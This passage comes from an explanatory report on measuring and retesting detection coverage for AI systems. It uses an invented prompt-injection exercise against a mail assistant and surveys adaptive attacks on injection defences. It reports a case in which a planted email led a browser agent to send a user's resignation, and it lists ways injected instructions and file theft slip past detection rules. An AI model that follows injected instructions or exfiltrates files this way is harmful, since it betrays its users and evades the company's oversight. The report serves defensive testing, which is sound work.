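Virkud and colleagues also checked whether different products use the same technique labels for the same threat. They searched the rule descriptions for named malware, vulnerabilities and attack groups, and found 37 threats that appeared in at least two of the commercial products. The products shared only 12.5% of the labels for those threats (37 of 296). For 19 threats, no two products had a label in common, and the labels matched completely for one. Nine threats appeared in all three products, which shared 4 of 141 labels.

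These percentages overstate the disagreement. Two products may have rules for different parts of an attack group's behaviour, and then their labels should differ. The study doesn't measure how often products label identical behaviour differently, but it gives examples.

One example involves nslookup, a standard program for looking up internet addresses. Elastic and Splunk had nearly identical rules that fire when someone runs it with certain options, but Elastic labelled the behaviour as controlling a hijacked machine and Splunk labelled it as stealing data. In another example, a single command would trigger rules in all three products. Elastic and Carbon Black filed it under the misuse of access tokens, while Splunk filed it under command-line use and changes to system processes.

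Both sets of labels are defensible, and one MITRE employee told the researchers that the variety might be a good thing. Variety is reasonable when labels help an analyst understand an alert, but it makes counts of labels unreliable, because a company could replace one product with another and see cells change colour even though it still detects the same behaviour. A company that assesses cyber risk told the researchers that some of its customers took 90% coverage to mean they were 90% secure.

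The same could easily happen with ATLAS. The mail assistant's file search fits both AI Agent Tool Invocation and Collection through AI Agent Tools, so two companies with the same rule could mark different techniques as covered.

### Counting campaigns instead

Howard (2026), in *Stop Measuring ATT&CK Coverage. Start Tracking Adversary Campaigns*, calls a coverage percentage "mostly decorative" if nobody knows its denominator or the quality of the controls behind it. He would replace it with a table showing, for each of up to 1,500 known attack campaigns, how many matching controls the company has and how many have fired in the past 30 days. In his example, 20 of about 95 controls for the group DarkSide have fired, which he takes as a strong sign that the group is in the network.

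The table would help a company see whether it has prepared for the attackers most likely to target it. The inference about DarkSide is weaker because attack groups share many techniques and ordinary administration can trigger the same rules, so 20 alerts in a month could come from 20 unrelated, harmless events. The alerts would be much stronger evidence if they came from the same few machines in a plausible order.

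There are also far fewer known campaigns against AI systems. ATLAS had 57 case studies in August 2026, and some of those are demonstrations by researchers. A team that runs a mail assistant could check its rules against the few case studies that involve similar agents, but it would still need a way to measure variation within each technique.

### Counting implementations

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid* (2026), released on 10 September, offers such a measure. According to Feffer's *Beyond the Heatmap* (2026), the method has two parts. *Implementation coverage* measures how many ways of carrying out a technique the rules can observe, and *detection quality* describes how good the signals behind those rules are.

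The first part is a simple fraction:

implementation coverage = implementations that the rules can observe / implementations known

Feffer's example technique is creating a scheduled task on Windows, which attackers use to make a program run later. An attacker can do this through PowerShell, the command-line program schtasks.exe, a direct change to the Registry (the Windows settings database) or a task definition in an XML file. A rule that detects only schtasks.exe would miss the Registry change. If a technique has eight known implementations and the rules can detect two, coverage is 2/8.

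The Center's calculator works this out from four components:

1. The *implementation catalogue* lists the steps in each implementation and what each step does to the system. The Center built it from ATT&CK's descriptions and from Atomic Red Team, a public library of small attack tests, using a language model to turn them into a common structure.
2. The *field mappings* connect those steps to particular log fields. They cover the Windows Security log and Sysmon, a free Microsoft program that records detailed activity on a computer.
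3. The *scoring dictionary* gives each log source and field a standard value for robustness and for precision.
4. The *rule reader* takes rules in Sigma format and extracts their logic, the fields they need and their ATT&CK tags.

The calculator matches the fields in a rule to the steps in the catalogue, counts the implementations that the rule can observe, and looks up its quality scores. Two teams that run it on the same rules should get the same answer, which is a clear improvement on each team deciding for itself what "covered" means.

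But the calculator only reads rule files and doesn't run attacks. A rule that depends on a log the company never switched on could still score well, just as it would turn a cell green. The language model could also have introduced mistakes into the catalogue, and Feffer gives no error rate for that step.

*Putting Detection Coverage to the Test*, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense study mentioned earlier, examined 144 Sigma rules for Windows. Its warning about links to ATT&CK agrees with Virkud and colleagues' results. However, 144 rules are a small part of Sigma, which already had more than 2,000 in 2022, and the Center was examining a problem that its own method is meant to solve.

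### Robustness and precision

A signal's *robustness* is how hard it is for an attacker to avoid or falsify it. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* (2025), the version before the September release, defines five levels of robustness. The right-hand column below applies them loosely to the mail assistant, with invented examples.

| Level | What the signal depends on | Example for the mail assistant |
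|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short-lived values | The sender's address, or an exact phrase in the email |
| 2 | A tool that the attacker brings | Formatting left behind by a program that writes injection emails |
| 3 | A tool that is already there | A call to `send_mail` |
| 4 | Something that some implementations need | An attachment sent to an outside address |
| 5 | Something that the whole technique needs | A company file's contents reaching an outsider through one of the assistant's tools |

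An attacker can change a sender's address in seconds but can't steal a file without getting its contents out. The blue team's first rule was at level 4, so it missed the pasted files. The second draft looks for both attachments and long passages from the file, which brings it closer to level 5.

*Precision* in Feffer's sense is how well a signal distinguishes malicious from harmless activity. A call to `send_mail` has low precision because the assistant makes one for every legitimate message. The scoring dictionary assigns this value to the log field in advance, so it doesn't measure precision in the usual sense, which is the share of a company's alerts that turn out to be attacks.

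A rule's measured precision can change while its signal's score in a dictionary stays the same. The sequence rule in the earlier invented example had 60% recall and raised two false alerts a day, so its measured precision was 60% when there were five attacks a day. With one attack a day, it would detect 0.6 attacks on average and still raise two false alerts, so its precision would fall to 23%. A team that uses both figures should call the dictionary score "signal precision" and the measured figure "alert precision", so that nobody mistakes the dictionary score for a measured false-alert rate.

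Measured precision can mislead too, if the test contains far more attacks than real traffic does. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* grades the detectors in NVIDIA's scanner by their F1 score, which combines precision *p* and recall *r*:

F1 = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*)

The scanner's documentation calls a score above 0.8 "excellent" and a score of 0.2 or less "critical". The same score, F1, also works for detection rules. On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and harmless sessions, the earlier text rule, with 80% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, would score 0.89, and the sequence rule would score 0.75. On a day with five attacks in 100,000 sessions, the text rule would score 0.07 and the sequence rule 0.60. The ranking reverses when attacks are as rare as they are in practice, so a precision or F1 figure is of little use without the share of attacks in the data.

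### What carries over to AI systems

The fraction and the idea of robustness apply to any system, but most of the Center's data does not. Its field mappings cover Windows logs, which don't record a mail assistant's tool calls. The mappings could still be useful for activity around an AI system, such as a coding agent starting programs on a Windows computer or, in the second scenario, an outsider logging in with a stolen password.

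The Center for Threat-Informed Defense could eventually build something similar for ATLAS. Its playbooks for prompt injection against chatbots could be a starting point, as Atomic Red Team's tests were for the Windows catalogue. A team should check for a published list before writing its own.

The Center's earlier work on logs is easier to adapt. Cunningham (2026) describes a way to rank log sources for "ambiguous" techniques, which look the same in typical logs whether the intent is malicious or harmless. The assistant's theft is an example, since staff routinely ask it to send files. The method uses six measures. Three concern the log itself: how detailed it is, how much data it produces and how quickly events arrive. The other three depend on the technique: how hard the log is to evade, how many implementations of the technique it can reveal and how much it shows about intent. The Center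 scores cost separately because it differs so much between teams.

For the mail assistant, the tool-call log would score well on most of these measures, but the log of employees' requests would score higher on intent.

The denominator is a harder problem, because the red team itself chose the eight implementations of the mail attack. Another team could reasonably have divided them differently, which would change the score without making the rule any better or worse. Three of the eight produced alerts: instructions in plain body text, in a quoted earlier message and in an attached document. If the team had treated plain, hidden and quoted text as one implementation called "email body", the score would have been 2/6, or 33%. If it had counted PDF, Word and spreadsheet attachments separately, and the rule had detected all three, the score would have been 5/10, or 50%.

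MITRE's definition would divide the list in yet another way, separating implementations by the path the attack takes and its interactions with the system. An instruction in French and one in English would probably count as the same implementation, because both lead to the same tool calls. But the language makes a big difference to a guardrail that reads the text. The red team's list also doesn't distinguish the pasted files and split sessions that defeated the first rule.

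The teams could solve this by keeping two lists. One would cover how the instruction gets in, for judging guardrails and text rules, and the other would cover how the file gets out, for judging sequence rules. Each score should appear next to the list it is based on, because a figure like "38% covered" doesn't show what the denominator contains.

### Three scores for the mail assistant

The next table divides the exercise's 60 thefts among the eight implementations. All the figures are invented, and the totals match those for the 200 attempts.

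| Where the instructions were | Thefts | With an alert | Logged, no alert | No usable log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text in the email body | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Text hidden by formatting | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Quoted earlier message | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Attached document | 12 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Attached image | 9 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Another language | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Encoded text | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Fragments over two emails | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
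| **Total** | **60** | **24** | **27** | **9** |

The company could report the result in three ways:

- On a tag-based grid, indirect prompt injection is green, because the rule has that tag.
- Implementation coverage is 3/8, or 37.5%.
- Detection among successful attacks is 24/60, or 40%.

The grid is green because it records only that a rule exists, so it would have been just as green before the exercise. The other two scores are close together by chance. Implementation coverage counts every implementation equally, however many thefts it produced, while the detection score counts every theft equally and so gives more weight to implementations that often get past the guardrail and the model.

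The 40% also averages two very different groups. The rule detected 24 of the 30 thefts (80%) from the three implementations it covers and none of the 30 from the other five. In this exercise, it would have missed any attacker who wrote in another language. If successful attacks came equally often from all eight implementations, the rate would be about 30%.

This 3/8 is stronger evidence than the calculator's figure because it comes from alerts that fired during attacks, but some of the zeros are based on very few thefts. Encoded text produced only two thefts. Both were missed, which is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true detection rate as high as 78%. The team should mark that implementation as uncertain. The red team could settle the question by repeating the encoded emails in the test copy with the guardrail off, so that more of them reach the model.

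The team also has to decide what counts as covered. If one alert in 25 thefts were enough, the numerator would include implementations whose detection is too unreliable to depend on. A sensible threshold is an alert on at least half the thefts, and all three implementations here pass it easily.

A manager can use the grid to find techniques that nobody has worked on. The blue team can use implementation coverage, especially alongside the table, to choose what to write or log next. The detection rate helps people decide how far to trust the alerts. If the company is considering whether to let the assistant send outside mail without approval, the important fact is that 36 of the 60 thefts raised no alert.

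A proposed fix can raise detection without raising coverage. If the blue team caught the six missed thefts in the three implementations it already covers, detection would rise to 50% while coverage stayed at 3/8. If it caught both encoded-text thefts instead, coverage would rise to 4/8 but detection only to 43%. Catching all nine thefts in another language would raise coverage to 4/8 and detection to 55%. That is the best place to start, because the logs for those nine are also already complete.

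## Retesting as attacks, models and catalogues change

Each result in the mail assistant's mapping describes one version of the assistant, one set of logs and one set of attacks. Any of these can change without anyone editing the mapping, so a row can go out of date in at least five ways:

- *A new model version* may follow injected instructions more often than the old one, or may start pasting files into messages where the old one attached them.
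- *A changed prompt, guardrail or tool* can open a route that the teams had ruled out, as the "tidy my mailbox" feature would.
- *A broken log feed* leaves the detection rule running with nothing to read. On the analysts' screens, this looks the same as a quiet day.
- *A new attack* may get past a rule that caught every older one.
- *A revised catalogue* changes the names and numbers in the mapping, even though the assistant is exactly as secure as before.

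### What ATT&CK v19 did to old tags

In April 2026, MITRE released ATT&CK v19, which split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. The new Stealth tactic covers ways of avoiding detection, such as disguising a malicious program as an ordinary one. Defense Impairment covers ways of disabling or breaking defences. Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* lists the consequences for anyone whose rules carry the old identifiers:

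| Old identifier | What happened in v19 | What the rule's owner should do |
|---|---|---|
| TA0005, Defense Evasion | MITRE retired the tactic and reused its number for Stealth | Choose between Stealth (TA0005) and Defense Impairment (TA0112) according to the attacker's intent |
| T1562, T1562.001 and T1562.006 | MITRE merged them into T1685, Disable or Modify Tools | Change the tag to T1685 |
| Other sub-techniques of T1562 | MITRE reissued them under new numbers in Defense Impairment | Look up each new number |

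Elastic's rule for weakened guardrails was tagged T1562.001, a technique that has since been retired. Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but a company that has written its own version must change the tag on its own. The rule will still fire with the old tag, because its query doesn't depend on it. However, Elastic's coverage grid leaves out custom rules tagged with retired techniques, so the company would see a gap where it has a working rule, and someone might spend a day writing a duplicate.

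MITRE reused the number TA0005, which had meant Defense Evasion, for Stealth. Each alert keeps the tags its rule had when the alert fired, and changing the rule doesn't change old alerts. A chart of TA0005 alerts over the year therefore counts Defense Evasion in March and Stealth in September. Elastic suggests searching for both TA0005 and TA0112 to keep the old and new alerts together. That search will still miss some alerts, because MITRE moved a few of the old Defense Evasion techniques to other tactics, such as Execution.

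Vendors took weeks to catch up. Elastic's *ATT&CK Navigator layer files*, which show the coverage of its public rules, still used version 18.1 on 13 May, two weeks after the release. Sumo Logic's *June 4th, 2026* (2026), an update from another log-analysis company, changed the tags on 89 rules more than five weeks after the release. Two of these rules monitor settings for Anthropic's Claude. One fires when someone turns off its compliance logging, and the other when someone deletes a restriction on which network addresses can connect.

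Version 20 followed in October and raised the number of enterprise techniques from 222 to 227. If a company had rules for 150 techniques, its coverage would fall from 68% to 66% even though its rules hadn't changed.

ATLAS has monthly releases, which can also change technique names. AML.T0053 kept its number when its name changed from LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, so a search for the new name would miss older results. A mapping can remain usable after such changes if each row has its own permanent number and records the catalogue's version beside the technique's identifier.

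### A retest schedule

Srivastava and colleagues argue that red teaming must be repeated, especially when an application's structure changes. A yearly exercise would be too infrequent for an assistant whose model may change several times a year, but repeating every test after each small edit would exhaust the staff. The hypothetical schedule below matches the test to the change.

| Trigger | Test | Owner |
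|---|---|---|
| The log shows a new model version, or the supplier announces one | Repeat all 200 attempts and compare how often the model follows the instructions | Red team lead |
| Someone changes the system prompt or guardrail | Repeat the 200 attempts and a set of ordinary sessions, with the old settings and with the new ones | Assistant's developer |
| Someone adds a tool or widens a permission | Redraw the system, reconsider every technique marked "ruled out", and attack the new routes | Assistant's developer |
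| A daily harmless test session fails to appear in the log store within 15 minutes | Repair the feed, then run one known attack in the test copy and wait for the alert | Head of detection |
| A researcher publishes a relevant attack, or the company suffers one | Reproduce it in the test copy, run it 25 times and add a row | Red team lead |
| MITRE releases a new version of ATLAS or ATT&CK | Compare identifiers and update tags; attack only if a new technique fits the drawing | Keeper of the mapping |
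| Three months pass without an exercise | Try four implementations that the blue team has not seen | Exercise coordinator |

The daily test session exists because a missing log produces no alert by itself. Elastic's *Update v8.19.16* describes a rule for a related problem. The rule fires when a computer raises a security alert and then sends no further telemetry, which could mean that an attacker has switched off the monitoring. It can't detect a feed that fails without a preceding alert.

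Small changes in the results may be due to chance. In the first exercise, the model followed the instruction in 60 of the 110 emails that reached it. If 110 emails also reach the new version, the two rates must differ by about 13 percentage points to be significantly different at the 95% level. The similarity between runs raises that threshold. A five-point change from 55%, in either direction, is therefore too small to justify rejecting an update or concluding that it made the model safer.

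### Attacks that the blue team hasn't seen

The second draft of the mail assistant's rule does much better than the first on the attacks the blue team used to write it. In this invented continuation, the team replays the logs of the original 60 thefts, and the rule fires on 50 of them (83%). Nine of the ten missed thefts left no usable log. Implementation coverage rises from 3/8 to 6/8. The two still uncovered are instructions in an image and fragments over two emails, where most thefts left nothing to search.

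The red team then prepares four new implementations without showing them to the blue team:

- an instruction in a supplier's document that is already in the file store;
- an instruction to describe the file in other words;
- an instruction to send the file in short pieces;
- a theft inside a reply that the employee asked the assistant to write.

| Test | Attempts | Thefts | Thefts with an alert |
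|---|---|---|---|
| Original 8 implementations | 200 | 60 | 50 (83%) |
| 4 new implementations | 100 | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The developers have now added the missing log fields, and all 30 new thefts left usable logs, so the 21 misses come from the rule. It matches only a file or a long passage from one, so it misses files that were reworded or split up. It also applies only when the assistant has read outside mail, and it excludes messages that the employee asked for.

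The Wilson intervals are 72% to 91% for the original attacks and 17% to 48% for the new ones. If runs of the same implementation are as correlated as guessed earlier (*ρ* = 0.3), the intervals widen to about 62–94% and 11–60%. The intervals still don't overlap, so the drop is probably real. But the red team knew the first scenario well and chose attacks it expected to be difficult, so four different attacks might have given a figure well above 30%.

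The company shouldn't combine the two results into 59 of 90 (66%), because that figure depends on how many new attacks the red team happened to write. The 83% covers attacks the blue team has studied, so the 30% is a better guide to the next attack from someone who has read about the old ones.

After the blue team has used the four new implementations to improve the rule, the next retest needs fresh ones from someone who didn't write the rule. The red team should therefore hold some new attacks back. If it shows the blue team all of them at once, the company will have no independent way to check the next fix.

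### Attackers who adapt

Even the four new implementations are a fixed test, because the red team wrote them in advance and didn't revise them when they failed. A real attacker can keep adjusting an attack until it works. Researchers have studied such adaptive attacks mainly against defences that try to prevent prompt injection, and those defences usually did far worse against them than on fixed test sets.

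*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. Most of the papers that proposed these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Two defences that only change how the prompt presents its contents let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones.

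Other studies found smaller but still serious failures. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences against indirect injection in 2025, and adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against every one. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested seven defences, and some that did well on fixed attacks let through up to 50% of adaptive ones. However, the fixed tests used 420 cases and the adaptive tests used only 40 from a "vulnerable subset", so the choice of cases may explain part of the gap. SecurityWeek reports that adapting the attacks on Google's Gemini 2.0 raised their success rate in 16 of 24 cases.

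Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) warns that training a model on known attacks may not protect it against unseen ones, even in a scenario covered in training, because handwritten attacks cover so few of the possibilities.

These results don't transfer directly to the mail assistant's sequence rule. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence by itself and gave the attacker a lot of computing power, while the assistant has several layers of defence. An outsider also learns less from a detection rule than from a guardrail. If the guardrail blocks an email, the outsider sees that no file arrived and can try something else, but they can't see an alert, at least until someone acts on it. The results are more worrying for rules that use a classifier or public text patterns, since an attacker can get a copy of those and test attacks against it privately.

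*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks, using a program that revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one kind that held up was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user received it and leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, the attacks targeted secrets placed in the system, and a short secret is easier to recognise in a reply than the substance of a contract, so the mail assistant's reworded files would be harder for such a filter to catch.

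A purple team can test a detection rule against adaptive attackers with little effort by giving the red team the rule's text and a day in the test copy of the system. The red team sees whether each theft raises an alert and revises the attack until one succeeds undetected. The mapping should record the number of attempts this took, which is more informative than another detection rate on a fixed set of attacks.

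### How developers attack and fix their own products

The closest published parallel to the mail assistant is Google's work on Gemini in Workspace, its mail and document service. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, describes the loop:

1. Google collects attacks from its own red teams, automated tools, outside researchers whom it pays for their discoveries, and public reports.
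2. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, assign it a technique and a type of harm, and give it an owner.
3. A program generates variants of the attack.
4. Engineers update the defences. Settings such as rules on which tools can follow each other are quickest to change, while filters that use machine learning need retraining.
5. Google simulates the attacks in Gmail, Docs and other applications, with the changed defence on and then off.

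The second step produces something very similar to the mapping's rows, and the last step isolates the effect of a single fix. Google also keeps some of the generated variants out of training and uses them for testing. This test is weaker if variants of the same attack are in both sets, because a filter could recognise that family and still miss a new kind of attack. Gavish quantifies only one gain, a 75% boost in generating synthetic data, which makes testing faster but doesn't show how many more attacks fail.

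OpenAI relies more on automated attackers. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to attack the agent in its Atlas browser, which is unrelated to MITRE's ATLAS catalogue. The attacking model could test each attempt in a simulator and see the agent's reasoning. In one case, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks and used records of them to improve its monitoring and other safeguards, but gave no figures for the improvement.

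Seven months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduced a stronger attacking model. OpenAI trained it against a group of defending models, then used it in training GPT-5.6. On OpenAI's hardest benchmark for direct prompt injection, GPT-5.6 Sol failed one sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. One class of direct attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and less than 10% against GPT-5.6 Sol.

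These are large gains, though OpenAI measured them itself. The most striking figure, GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% failure rate against GPT-Red's direct injections, is the least informative because the model had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. The research paper, also titled *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the attacker had less practice with images and with attacks spread over several turns. The mail assistant's image and fragment attacks may fall into those gaps.

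The two attack studies differ on whether human or automated attackers are more effective. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues considered human red-teamers the most effective. In OpenAI's 2026 comparison, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13%. Automated attackers probably improved a great deal between the two studies, but OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so most purple teams will still need people to invent new attacks.

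Microsoft uses repeated rounds of red teaming and mitigation, which it calls "break-fix" cycles. According to its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026), a year of red teaming also led it to update its catalogue, whose first edition, from April 2025, drew largely on interviews and predictions. OpenAI describes reproducing each jailbreak reported after release, mitigating it and testing again.

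Most of the gains in these accounts are in prevention. They show that a model resists more attacks, but not that a blue team notices the ones that succeed. A company that rents its model receives the improvement as a new version, which is the first trigger in the retest schedule. The new version could make the injection much rarer but also send files in a different way, which would break the detection rule.

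### Matching threat reports to rules automatically

Reading a long report on a new attack and checking it against hundreds of detection rules can take days. Microsoft has built a workflow that uses language models for the first pass. It splits the report into sections and extracts the attacker's behaviours. It then assigns each behaviour to an ATT&CK technique with a separate request to the model, and searches the company's detection rules for similar text. A language model reviews the closest matches and labels each behaviour "likely covered" or "likely gap".

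The search compares descriptions, so it can return a rule that seems relevant but doesn't detect the attack. Microsoft warns that a matching rule may cover only part of the attack or need logs the company doesn't collect. For example, a text search could easily match Elastic's encoding rule to the mail assistant's theft, which that rule can't detect.

Microsoft also found that the models can give different answers on different runs and miss details in long documents. It recommends fixed output formats, a test set with known answers, and human review of the final list of techniques and of every decision about coverage. Microsoft says the workflow extracted behaviours about as well as security experts did, but its post gives no numbers.

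Independent tests suggest that the models are useful but make systematic mistakes. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) gave three models 45 reports on the behaviour of suspicious programs, in which people had labelled 254 ATT&CK techniques. The baseline, a set of public Sigma rules, found 37 of these and wrongly reported 160 others. The models found techniques that the rules missed, with far fewer false positives. But all three missed masquerading, which was present in 21 reports, and for ten techniques every model both missed real cases and reported others without evidence. Asking a second model to check the first would not catch mistakes that all the models make.

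Matching detection rules to attack techniques may be harder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of work on decoy systems that record attackers, cites one study in which GPT-4 labelled logs with 72% accuracy. In another study, on rules for network traffic, older machine-learning methods were consistently more accurate than language models. Newer models may well have closed the gap, but a team would have to check that on its own rules.

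In Microsoft's workflow, a false "covered" label can hide a weakness for months because nobody looks again, whereas a false "gap" only leads to an unnecessary test. It makes sense to enter every automated match in the mapping as "claimed". A person then confirms that the logs exist and that the rule's conditions fit the attack, and the red team runs the attack before anyone changes the label to "tested".

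### Whether purple teaming improves detection

None of these studies or company accounts compares blue teams that took part in purple-team exercises with similar teams that did not. The adaptive-attack studies support trying new attacks, and OpenAI's figures support repeated attack and repair, but neither isolates the effect of having attackers and defenders work together.

The mail assistant's numbers are invented, and even real ones wouldn't show whether the improvement depended on purple-teaming. The number of thefts that triggered an alert rose from 24 to 50 out of 60, but an engineer working alone with the same logs might have noticed that the first rule ignored pasted text. Jardine's second round of tests on the file-sharing portal has the same limitation, since the developers might have improved their logs after reading an ordinary report.

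A company with many AI systems could fairly test whether purple-team exercises improve detection more than written reports do. It would pick 20 techniques and randomly assign ten to purple-team exercises. For the other ten, the red team would send a written report, and the blue team would get the same number of staff hours to act on it. A separate red team would then attack using new implementations of all 20 techniques, unseen by the original red and blue teams. The company would compare the share of successful attacks detected and the number of false alerts between the two groups of techniques. The test would probably understate the benefit of the exercises, because some improvements, such as a new log field, can help detect techniques in both groups. With only 20 techniques, it would also reveal only a large difference.
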